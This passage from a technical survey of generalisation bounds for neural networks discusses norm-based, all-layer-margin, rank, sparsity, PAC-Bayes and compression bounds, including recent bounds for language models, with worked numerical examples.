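Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, combine loss augmentation with a proof that counts each convolutional filter only once, however often the layer applies it. Their simplest example has one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer. If $T$ limits the length of the hidden signal on the training data, the complexity term is $R/\sqrt m$, up to constants and logarithms, with

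$$R^{2/3}=\Big[B_0D_1\max\Big(\frac1T,\frac{\rho\sqrt p}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]^{2/3}+\Big[\frac{T\,D_2}{\gamma}\Big]^{2/3}.$$

$B_0$ is the largest length of an image patch under the filter, and $p$ is the number of positions left after pooling, which merges neighbouring positions. $D_1$ and $D_2$ limit how far the two layers have moved from their initial weights, in the (2,1) norm for the filters and the Frobenius norm for the last layer. $\rho$ is the largest allowed row length in the last layer.

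The second bracket is the last layer's contribution. An ordinary covering proof would have $B$ times the first layer's spectral norm in place of $T$. For example, a filter of nine ones has spectral norm 9. If it multiplies the norm of every training image by at most 3, $T$ is $3B$ instead of $9B$. The entry $1/T$ accounts for the augmented loss, which changes quickly with the hidden signal when $T$ is small.

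The number of classes appears explicitly only in a logarithm, and $R$ goes to zero as the weights approach their initial values. The theorem assumes that all the limits are chosen before training. For deeper networks, Ledent and colleagues use the same technique to replace the spectral norms with Lipschitz constants measured on the data. Later bounds for low-rank and sparse layers also use this technique.

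### A margin for all layers

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, took a simpler approach by redefining the margin. They add to each layer's output a perturbation $\delta_i$ scaled by the norm of that layer's input. The all-layer margin $\mu(x)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$ that makes the network misclassify $x$.

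A chain of ten one-unit layers, each with weight 2, maps the input 1 to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If the sign of the output determines the class, the output margin is 1,024. With the perturbations, the output becomes $(2+\delta_1)(2+\delta_2)\cdots(2+\delta_{10})$. The all-layer margin is only 2, because a perturbation of $-2$ in any one layer brings this product to zero.

This definition keeps errors from multiplying. Suppose we replace each layer $f_i$ by a similar layer $\hat f_i$, and the difference between them is at most $\epsilon_i$ times the length of the input. We can add this difference to $\delta_i$, so that every later layer receives exactly the same signal as before. The all-layer margin therefore changes by at most $\sqrt{\sum_i\epsilon_i^2}$, with no factor for the stretching in later layers. If a cover of layer $i$ at scale $\epsilon$ has a logarithmic size of at most $C_i^2/\epsilon^2$,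 then a network with zero training error has a true error of at most about

$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt m}\;\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac1{\mu(x_k)^2}}\;\ln^2m,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the training inputs.

Unlike the Jacobian bounds, this theorem does not require smooth activations or large pre-activations. However, the all-layer margin is a minimum over perturbations of every layer and is hard to compute exactly. Searching for a small harmful perturbation gives only an upper estimate of the margin, and using it in the formula could make the bound too small to be valid.

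For smooth activations, Wei and Ma prove a lower limit on $\mu(x)$ that one can compute. Its main ingredient for layer $i$ is

$$\frac{s_{i-1}(x)\,\lVert J_{d\leftarrow i}(x)\rVert_2}{\gamma(x)},$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is the output margin. Further terms account for how the Jacobians change near $x$. All three quantities come from the same example. Suppose one image has a signal of length 10 and a Jacobian of norm 1, another has a signal of length 1 and a Jacobian of norm 10, and both have margin 1. The expression is 10 for both images. The earlier Jacobian bounds use the maximum of each quantity over the training set, which would give 100.

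The resulting bound can shrink at a rate close to $1/m$ if every training example has a large all-layer margin. At the usual $1/\sqrt m$ rate, it is still large for ordinary networks. With 50,000 examples, the factor $\ln^2m/\sqrt m$ alone is 0.52. If training makes a dense change with a Frobenius norm of 1 to each of ten 1,000-unit layers, and every sensitivity term is 1, the bound is about 1,400, ignoring constants.

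Wei and Ma also used the idea in training. At each step, their algorithm finds perturbations of the hidden layers that increase the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss under those perturbations. The table gives the lowest validation error during a single run of a 16-layer WideResNet.

| Training data | Standard training | With layer perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.15% | 3.42% |
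| CIFAR-10 without augmentation | 9.59% | 6.74% |
| CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels randomized | 9.43% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.12% | 19.14% |
| CIFAR-100 without augmentation | 31.94% | 26.09% |

The method lowered the error in every setting. Dropout, which also perturbs hidden layers, did not give the same improvement. As with the penalty of Jin and colleagues, the improvement does not require the bound itself to be small.

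### Which spectral norms remain

Most of these bounds still contain spectral norms. The bounds that avoid the product of norms use the norms of measured Jacobians, or of one weight matrix at a time.

| Bound | Spectral norms in the formula |
|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Jacobians on the training data, and each weight matrix separately |
| Wei and Ma, augmented loss | Jacobians on the training data, including those of single layers |
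| Wei and Ma, computable all-layer bound | Jacobians at each training example |
| Ledent and colleagues, fully connected networks without augmentation | product over all layers except the last |
| Ledent and colleagues, two-layer convolutional example | none |

These results are consistent with the lower bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and Golowich and colleagues, because those bounds apply to the class of all networks with given norms, and the networks that satisfy the measured limits form a smaller class.

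### Local Lipschitz constants

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, divides the space of inputs into $N$ cells before seeing the data. Let $m_i$ be the number of training examples in cell $i$, $L_i$ the Lipschitz constant of the loss within that cell, and $\lambda_i$ the average distance between a training example and a random new input in the same cell. If $n$ cells contain training examples and the loss is between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

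$$\sum_i\frac{m_i}m\lambda_iL_i+(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2N/\delta)}m}+\frac{2n\ln(2N/\delta)}m .$$

The sum bounds how much the loss can change between a training example and a new input in the same cell. The other two terms account for the difference between each cell's share of the training examples and its true probability.

Smaller cells reduce $\lambda_i$ but increase $n$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last two terms stay below 1 only if $n$ is at most about 460, so an average cell must contain more than 100 training examples. If inputs in the same cell are 0.5 apart on average, the local Lipschitz constants must average less than 2. For photographs, which have thousands of coordinates, a few hundred cells can keep distances small only if the images form tight clusters.

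The theorem allows the loss to jump on a set of inputs with probability zero, and it needs no Lipschitz constant for empty cells. But the Lipschitz constant $L_i$ must hold throughout each occupied cell. The largest Jacobian norm at the training examples gives only a lower estimate of $L_i$, so the theorem does not show how to extend bounds based on measured Jacobians to new inputs.

### Normalization layers

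Than applies this theorem to networks with normalization layers. Batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it shrinks differences in units with high variance. Layer normalization does the same with the mean and standard deviation of all units in a layer for one input. If layer $i$ divides by $\sigma_i$, the product in the bound becomes

$$\prod_{i=1}^d\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert_2}{\sigma_i}.$$

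Unlike the product of norms, this bound does not grow when training increases the weights without changing the predictor, because scaling up a layer's weights also scales up $\sigma_i$.

For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Than reports a product of weight norms of about $10^{50}$ and a reduction factor of about $10^{-25}$ from 20 batch normalization layers. Multiplying them gives about $10^{25}$, which is still far too large for a useful bound. The theorem also covers only plain feedforward networks, while ResNet18 has residual connections.

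The reduction also depends on strong assumptions:

- Every unit needs a large variance. With batch normalization, the unit with the smallest standard deviation determines how much the layer can stretch a difference. Than instead uses the length of the vector of all values $1/\sigma$, which is a valid upper limit but can be much larger. For 512 units with standard deviation 10, it gives 2.3, although the layer shrinks every difference by a factor of 10.
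- Layer normalization needs a large variance at every relevant input. An input that gives all units the same value has variance zero, and only a small constant in the denominator then prevents division by zero. If that constant is $10^{-5}$, the layer can stretch differences by a factor of about 316.
- The analysis leaves out the scale and shift that normalization layers usually learn. A learned scale equal to $\sigma_i$ would cancel the reduction completely. Than acknowledges that the effect of these parameters on generalization remains unclear.

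### The Gaussian width of loss gradients

Another approach measures the complexity of the loss gradients instead of the network's outputs. The Gaussian width of a set $A$ of vectors is

$$\omega(A)=\mathbb E_g\sup_{a\in A}\langle a,g\rangle,$$

where $g$ has independent standard normal entries. It measures how well members of the set can align with random noise. A ball of radius $G$ in $k$ dimensions has a width of about $G\sqrt k$, even if it lies in a space with many more dimensions.

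For every setting of the weights that training might reach, we join the loss gradients of all $m$ examples into one vector and divide it by $\sqrt m$. Let $\omega$ be the average width of the set of these vectors over random training sets, and let $G$ be the largest norm of any single gradient. A standard chaining argument, which approximates the set at finer and finer scales, shows that the expected largest difference between the training gradient and the true gradient is of order $(\omega+G)/\sqrt m$.

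Turning this into a guarantee about the loss requires another assumption, called gradient domination. Its simplest form is that the true loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the length of its gradient. If training ends at a point where the training gradient is zero, the true gradient is small there, so the true loss is close to its minimum. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, since it rules out any point where the true gradient is zero but the true loss is not minimal.

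The bound then depends largely on the number of directions in which the gradients vary. With $G=1$, 50,000 examples and ten million directions, $\omega/\sqrt m$ is about 14. This ratio falls below 1 only if the gradients vary in fewer than 50,000 directions, or vary very little in the others. Measuring the gradients of a single trained network is not enough to show this, because the width is a supremum over all the weights that training might reach.

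The product of norms can also reappear in $G$. The gradient with respect to a layer's weights combines the signal entering the layer with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Without further limits on the allowed weights, the gradient's worst-case length contains the product of the other layers' spectral norms.

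## Do low rank, sparsity and compression give tighter guarantees?

Bounds based on rank or sparsity can avoid most of the looseness caused by the product of spectral norms, but they are still vacuous for networks of ordinary size. Informative bounds usually apply to a randomized or compressed network. One recent method uses held-out data to bound the error of the trained network itself.

### Splitting a weight matrix in two

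Counting parameters charges the same for a tiny weight as for a large one. Norm-based bounds charge little for tiny weights, but they multiply the norms of all the layers. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use both methods on the same matrix. They measure a matrix with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ by its Schatten quasi-norm,

$$\lVert W\rVert_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p=\sum_k s_k^p,\qquad 0<p\le2 .$$

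At $p=2$ this sum is the squared Frobenius norm. As $p$ approaches 0, the contribution of each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank. The prefix "quasi" indicates that the triangle inequality fails for $p<1$.

Suppose an $h\times h$ layer has Schatten quasi-norm at most $M$. The proof covers it as follows.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$. The singular values above $\tau$, with their directions, form the large part of the matrix, and the rest form the remainder.
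2. Each singular value above $\tau$ adds more than $\tau^p$ to the sum, so there are at most $M^p/\tau^p$ of them. The large part therefore has low rank, and about $2hM^p/\tau^p$ numbers describe it. Counting these numbers gives the logarithmic size of its cover, up to a logarithmic factor.
3. The remainder may have full rank, but its squared Frobenius norm is at most $h\tau^2$. A norm-based cover at scale $\epsilon$ has logarithmic size of about $h\tau^2B^2/\epsilon^2$.
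4. Raising $\tau$ makes the first cover smaller and the second larger. The best compromise gives a total of about $h\,(MB/\epsilon)^{2p/(p+2)}$.

For example, a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01 has full rank and a million entries. The part with singular values above $\tau=0.1$ has rank 10 and takes about 20,000 numbers to describe, and the remainder has a Frobenius norm of only 0.31.

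### The rank bound

To state the result for a whole network, let $r_i(p)=\sum_k(s_k/s_1)^p$ for the singular values of layer $i$. This is a soft version of the rank. It equals the rank in the limit $p\to0$ and the stable rank at $p=2$. If all layers use the same $p$, the main term of the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sqrt{\frac dm\sum_{i=1}^d h^{\frac{2p+2}{p+2}}\Big(\frac{dB}\gamma\prod_{j=1}^d\lVert W_j\rVert_2\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}r_i(p)^{\frac2{p+2}}}.$$

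The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, so we can choose the best one for each layer after training. As $p\to0$, the main term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,h\sum_{i=1}^d\operatorname{rank}(W_i)}{m}} .$$

The product of spectral norms now appears only in a logarithm, which contributes one of the factors of $d$. For general $p$, the whole bound grows with the product to the power $p/(p+2)$, which is at most 1/2, compared with 1 in the PAC-Bayesian bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

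The table shows the effect for ten layers, each with the singular values of the example matrix, for 50,000 training examples and $B/\gamma=1$. In the last column, every singular value is 1.5 times as large. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Spectral norms 1 | Spectral norms 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayesian norm-based bound | 14 | 820 |
| Rank bound, $p=2$ | 45 | 340 |
| Rank bound, $p=1$ | 26 | 101 |
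| Rank bound, $p\to0$ | 45 | 45 |

With norms of 1, the norm-based bound is the smallest. The rank bound does not reduce to it at $p=2$ because some dependence on the layer's dimensions remains. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias towards parameter counting. With norms of 1.5, the rank bound is much smaller, but its best value occurs as $p\to0$, which is the same as counting parameters because the matrices have full rank.

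If the 990 small singular values were exactly zero, the last row would be 4.5 in both columns, which is still vacuous. Even with layers of rank one, the lowest possible, the term would be 1.4.

There is some reason to expect trained matrices to be close to low rank. Weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared weights. In a linear network of depth $d$ that computes the matrix $A$, the smallest possible value of this sum is

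$$d\sum_k s_k(A)^{2/d},$$

so weight decay on the layers amounts to a Schatten penalty on their product, with $p=2/d$. For ten layers, a single singular value of 1 costs 10, while two singular values of 0.71 cost 18.7, although both matrices have a Frobenius norm of 1. In a one-layer network, the two would cost the same. For networks with activation functions, Ledent and colleagues cite results that show a similar effect under specific conditions.

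When a bound is tighter for low-rank matrices, zero is usually a better reference matrix than the random initial weights, unlike in older norm-based bounds. This is because subtracting a random matrix from a low-rank one gives a matrix that is no longer low-rank.

### The sparsity bound

Nong and Ledent apply the same splitting to individual weights instead of singular values. Their measure of a layer is the sum of $|w|^p$ over its entries, with $0<p\le1$. The large part contains a few big weights, which they cover by counting, and the remainder contains many small weights, which they cover by their norm. As $p\to0$, the sum becomes the number of nonzero weights, $\lVert W_i\rVert_0$, and the main term of the bound becomes

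$$\sqrt{\frac{d\sum_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_0}{m}} .$$

The proof takes a union bound over all possible patterns of zero weights, so it works even when the pattern isn't known in advance. This adds little to the bound. A layer with a million positions and 10,000 nonzero weights has about $e^{56{,}000}$ patterns, so each nonzero weight adds only 5.6 to the logarithm.

For larger $p$, the product of spectral norms is again raised to the power $p/(p+2)$, which is now at most 1/3. Both papers also use loss augmentation to replace the norms of the earlier layers with measured signal lengths, but the norms of the later layers remain.

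Low rank, sparsity or compressibility can tighten a bound only if the bound depends on a measure of that structure. The table gives the order of the number of examples each bound requires for a single linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, in the limit $p\to0$.

| Weight matrix | Counting all weights | Rank bound | Sparsity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, no zeros on the diagonal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
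| Rank one, no zero entries | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The rank bound counts every entry of the diagonal matrix, which has full rank, and the sparsity bound counts every entry of the rank-one matrix, which has no zeros. About 3,000 numbers describe the sum of the two matrices, but the sum generally has nearly full rank and few zeros, so both bounds require about a million examples. Nong and Ledent name combinations of sparse and low-rank weights as future work.

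### An experiment on CIFAR-10

Nong and Ledent computed both bounds for networks with three convolutional layers (64, 128 and 256 channels) followed by five fully connected layers. They varied the width of the fully connected layers from 400 to 1,000, which multiplies the number of weights between two such layers by 6.25. During training they penalized the sum of $|w|^{0.5}$ to make the weights approximately sparse, then searched for the best $p$ in each layer after training.

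Both bounds were much smaller than a bound that counts all parameters, and the sparsity bound grew more slowly with width. With loss augmentation, the search selected larger values of $p$. This is expected because augmentation reduces the norm factors, so relying on norms increases the bound less.

The calculation drops the logarithmic terms, so these values can be used to compare the sizes of the bounds but are not guaranteed error rates. The penalty also pushes the weights towards sparsity, so the experiment does not measure how sparse they would be after ordinary training.

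Nong and Ledent write that the bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale for large and deep architectures". They add that all uniform convergence bounds without data-dependent priors share this limitation. In the formula for $p\to0$, with ten layers and 50,000 examples, the main term is below 1, as a useful bound requires, only if the whole network has fewer than 5,000 nonzero weights. For layers of 1,000 units, that is fewer than one nonzero weight for every two units.

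### Units that stay switched off

A network with dense weights can still have sparse activations if each input leaves many units off. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, use this sparsity in a PAC-Bayesian bound for the trained network itself. If a unit is off and stays off when we add noise to the weights, the noise on its incoming weights doesn't affect the output.

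Their proof uses Nagarajan and Kolter's method of removing the noise, but requires only some number $s$ of units in each layer to be safely off, meaning that their pre-activations are far enough below zero, rather than every pre-activation to be far from zero. The other $h-s$ units may switch on or off, so one unit near zero no longer makes the bound useless. Training examples without enough safely inactive units count as additional errors.

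With $s$ units off in each layer, only submatrices with $h-s$ rows and columns matter. The inactive units differ between inputs, so the proof has to cover all such submatrices, which costs a logarithm. The width in the noise estimate becomes

$$h_{\text{eff}}=(h-s)\ln h .$$

For 1,000 units with 900 safely off, the effective width is about 690. With 800 off, it is about 1,380, which is larger than the actual width. At this size, the effective width is smaller than the actual width only if fewer than about 14% of the units can be active.

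The KL term no longer contains a product over layers, because the noise is a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of each layer's size. The product instead appears in the margin that a training example must have to count as correct. For ten layers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this margin is 42% of the largest score that the norms of the submatrices allow. If real margins are a thousandth of that largest score, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 400 times smaller, which makes the KL term about 160,000 times larger. A large product therefore still loosens the bound, although inactive units reduce the product.

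On MNIST, Muthukumar and Sulam obtained non-vacuous bounds in some settings for networks with more weights than training examples. These bounds required a data-dependent prior, which they centred on a network trained on 5% of the data. They then penalized the final network's distance from that first network.

### Keeping the noise

If we only need a guarantee for the noisy network instead of the trained one, we can leave out the perturbation lemma and the matrix concentration inequality. To apply the PAC-Bayes theorem, we then need the noisy network's training error, which we can estimate by sampling its weights, and the KL divergence, which we can calculate.

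We can also train the network to make the bound small. Each weight gets its own mean and standard deviation, and gradient descent adjusts these to reduce the training error plus a penalty for the KL divergence. Zhang and Louis credit Dziugaite and Roy with using this method in 2017 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. The guarantee covers a predictor that draws new weights at random for each prediction.

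Later work tightened these bounds with data-dependent priors. One part of the training data determines the prior, and the bound uses only the rest, so the prior is still independent of the data in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues report recent values that hold with 99% confidence:

| Dataset | Share of data used for the prior | KL divergence | Test error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
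| MNIST | 20% | 4.68 | 0.82% | 2.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60–70% | 1.62 | 11.33% | 14.04% |

A divergence of 1.62 means that the posterior is almost the same as the prior, so nearly all the learning happened before training on the data that the theorem covers. Those examples serve mainly as a test set for the pretrained network. The bound is valid and tight, but it does not explain how the pretrained network became good.

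### Counting the bits of a compressed network

Compression bounds refine the union bound for a finite class, in which each of $M$ predictors costs $\ln M$. If a code describes a predictor in $L$ bits, we can give that predictor a prior probability of about $2^{-L}$, and it costs $L\ln2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor that the code can describe then has a true error of at most

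$$\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With 50,000 examples, the square root is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 18 kilobytes. The 1,649,402-weight classifier from the random-label experiment would take about 206 kilobytes even at one bit per weight, so a useful bound requires much stronger compression.

In 2018, Arora and colleagues measured how well a network's layers withstand perturbations and related this to the length of a compressed description, according to Bazinet and colleagues. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that the resulting bound applies to the compressed network and not to the original. This is true of compression bounds in general.

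*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks of practical size, using a standard training and compression pipeline. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight". It estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the bound on test error would then be about 36%, which is the 10% training error plus about 26 percentage points for the compressed size. The actual test error is 30%.

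Later methods compress the network during training. They restrict the weights to a random low-dimensional subspace, so a short list of coordinates describes the whole network, then round and encode these coordinates. With pretraining, the resulting code can be very small. Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training data and encoded only the changes from further training, which took about 0.03 kilobytes. The compressed network has a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. They note that the further training improved the network only marginally, if at all.

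### Language models

Language models have far more training data, but also far more parameters. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which is roughly optimal for a given computing budget. They used a concentration inequality for martingales, which allows for the dependence between tokens in a text. Their inequality also takes the variance of the loss into account. This variance and the error from rounding the weights both shrink as models grow, so the bounds improve.

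Let $C$ be the description length per training token, multiplied by $\ln2$. Without its variance and confidence terms, the bound adds about $C\ln V+\sqrt{2C}$ to the training loss, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With 20 training tokens per parameter, four bits per parameter and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the added amount is about 2.0. One bit per parameter would reduce it to about 0.64. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

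Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reach roughly one bit per parameter by encoding the training process instead of the weights. They train a student model on text that it generates itself, under the guidance of a teacher model trained on real data:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed.
2. The teacher accepts one batch, by a rule that makes the accepted text look like a random sample from the teacher.
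3. The code records only the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the list of numbers can regenerate the batches and repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher. Recording a choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. If the two are already close, the first candidate is usually good enough, and recording it takes close to zero bits. The code length therefore depends on how much the student still has to learn from the teacher, not directly on the number of weights.

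The resulting bounds for compute-optimal models, including ones with billions of parameters, are tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assume that rounding loses no accuracy. The bounds tighten as models grow because the number of bits per parameter falls. Larger models also need fewer bits in total to reach the same loss.

The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. The number of candidates needed to find an acceptable batch grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so producing the code would be too slow. For now, the method is mainly a way to calculate the code's length.

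Fine-tuning is easier to certify, because the code only has to describe the changes to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study models trained to produce answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. They first fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B as a teacher, without a limit on size. They then train a student to imitate the teacher while changing very few numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. On average, the student's changes compress to about 1/14,800 of the size of the teacher's.

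Because the model's answers are random, Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers separately from the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the question, the model and those numbers, so the usual compression argument applies.

The bounds cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence is 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's performance. The training sets are large, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million questions. The guarantee holds only for new questions from the same distribution, and it requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, which is difficult to check when the questions are public.

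### Certifying the trained network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues transfer such guarantees to the trained network. Let $f$ be the trained network and $g$ a surrogate that has a good bound of its own. Whenever $f$ is wrong and $g$ is right, the two give different answers. Therefore

$$\text{error of }f\;\le\;\text{error of }g+\text{probability that }f\text{ and }g\text{ disagree}.$$

Measuring disagreement requires inputs that neither network has seen, but no labels. The networks can have any architecture and any training method. In the image experiments, Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,800 images from MNIST and 9,000 from CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the two image classifiers whose norm-based bounds were vacuous.

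| Surrogate | Convolutional network on MNIST | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomized network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Trained on examples chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| *Actual test error* | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Disagreement between $f$ and its compressed surrogate accounts for much of the looseness. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate has a bound of 20.15%, and disagreement adds about 15 percentage points. The bound for $f$ includes this disagreement whether $f$ is worse or better than the surrogate, and here $f$ is much better.

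The random subset gives the best result on both datasets because the surrogate is built without the rest of the training data. That data therefore serves as an ordinary test set, and the surrogate's complexity doesn't enter the bound.

With labels for 9,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the ResNet18's error at about 7.4%, tighter than the 17.36% from the best surrogate. Surrogates are therefore most useful when labels are expensive and unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

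The same inequality can also bound the difference in error between two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. For DistilBERT and GPT-2, two language models that classify product reviews, it shows that rounding each model's weights to four bits increases its error by at most about 2 percentage points.

### Tightness and explanation

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compression alone can explain many generalization properties of neural networks. Zhang and Louis disagree. They split the paper's bound into a KL term and the compressed network's training error, and calculated each for different amounts of training data. The KL term stayed almost constant on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the sample grew. The training error was large and rose towards the compressed network's test error. They think the bound is tight mainly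 because these two errors are close, even though the original network would fit its training data almost perfectly.

I think this objection is right about explanation, but it does not weaken the certificate. A constant KL term divided by a growing $m$ still gives a shrinking penalty, and the compressed network still has the guaranteed error rate. However, the theorem takes that network's training error as given. It explains why the network does about as well on new data as on its training data, but not why CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, why training finds networks that compress well, or where the original network's additional accuracy comes from.

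The length of Qiu and colleagues' code depends more on the data. For models trained on five billion tokens, the code is short for random strings and simple repetition, longer for images and longest for text. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, which correctly predicts a growing gap between training and test loss. Compression thus comes closer to describing what a model learns, although the code never gets shorter when the model forgets something.

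Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on functions instead of weights. Take the prior to be the distribution of randomly initialized networks, and let the posterior be the same distribution restricted to networks that fit the training data. The KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\ln\frac1{\Pr(\text{a random network fits the training data})} .$$

If this probability is $10^{-1000}$, the divergence is about 2,300, which is small enough for a non-vacuous bound with 50,000 examples. Easy datasets should have higher probabilities than hard ones, and therefore smaller bounds. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the actual errors, ranked the datasets correctly, and decreased along with the error as the amount of data grew.

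This comes closer to an explanation, because on this account simple initialization already favours functions that fit natural data. But Zhang and Louis calculate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network and leaves out the features that a real network learns during training. The guarantee is for a random network that fits the data, so it is the same for every optimizer and learning rate and cannot explain why one training method produces a better network than another.
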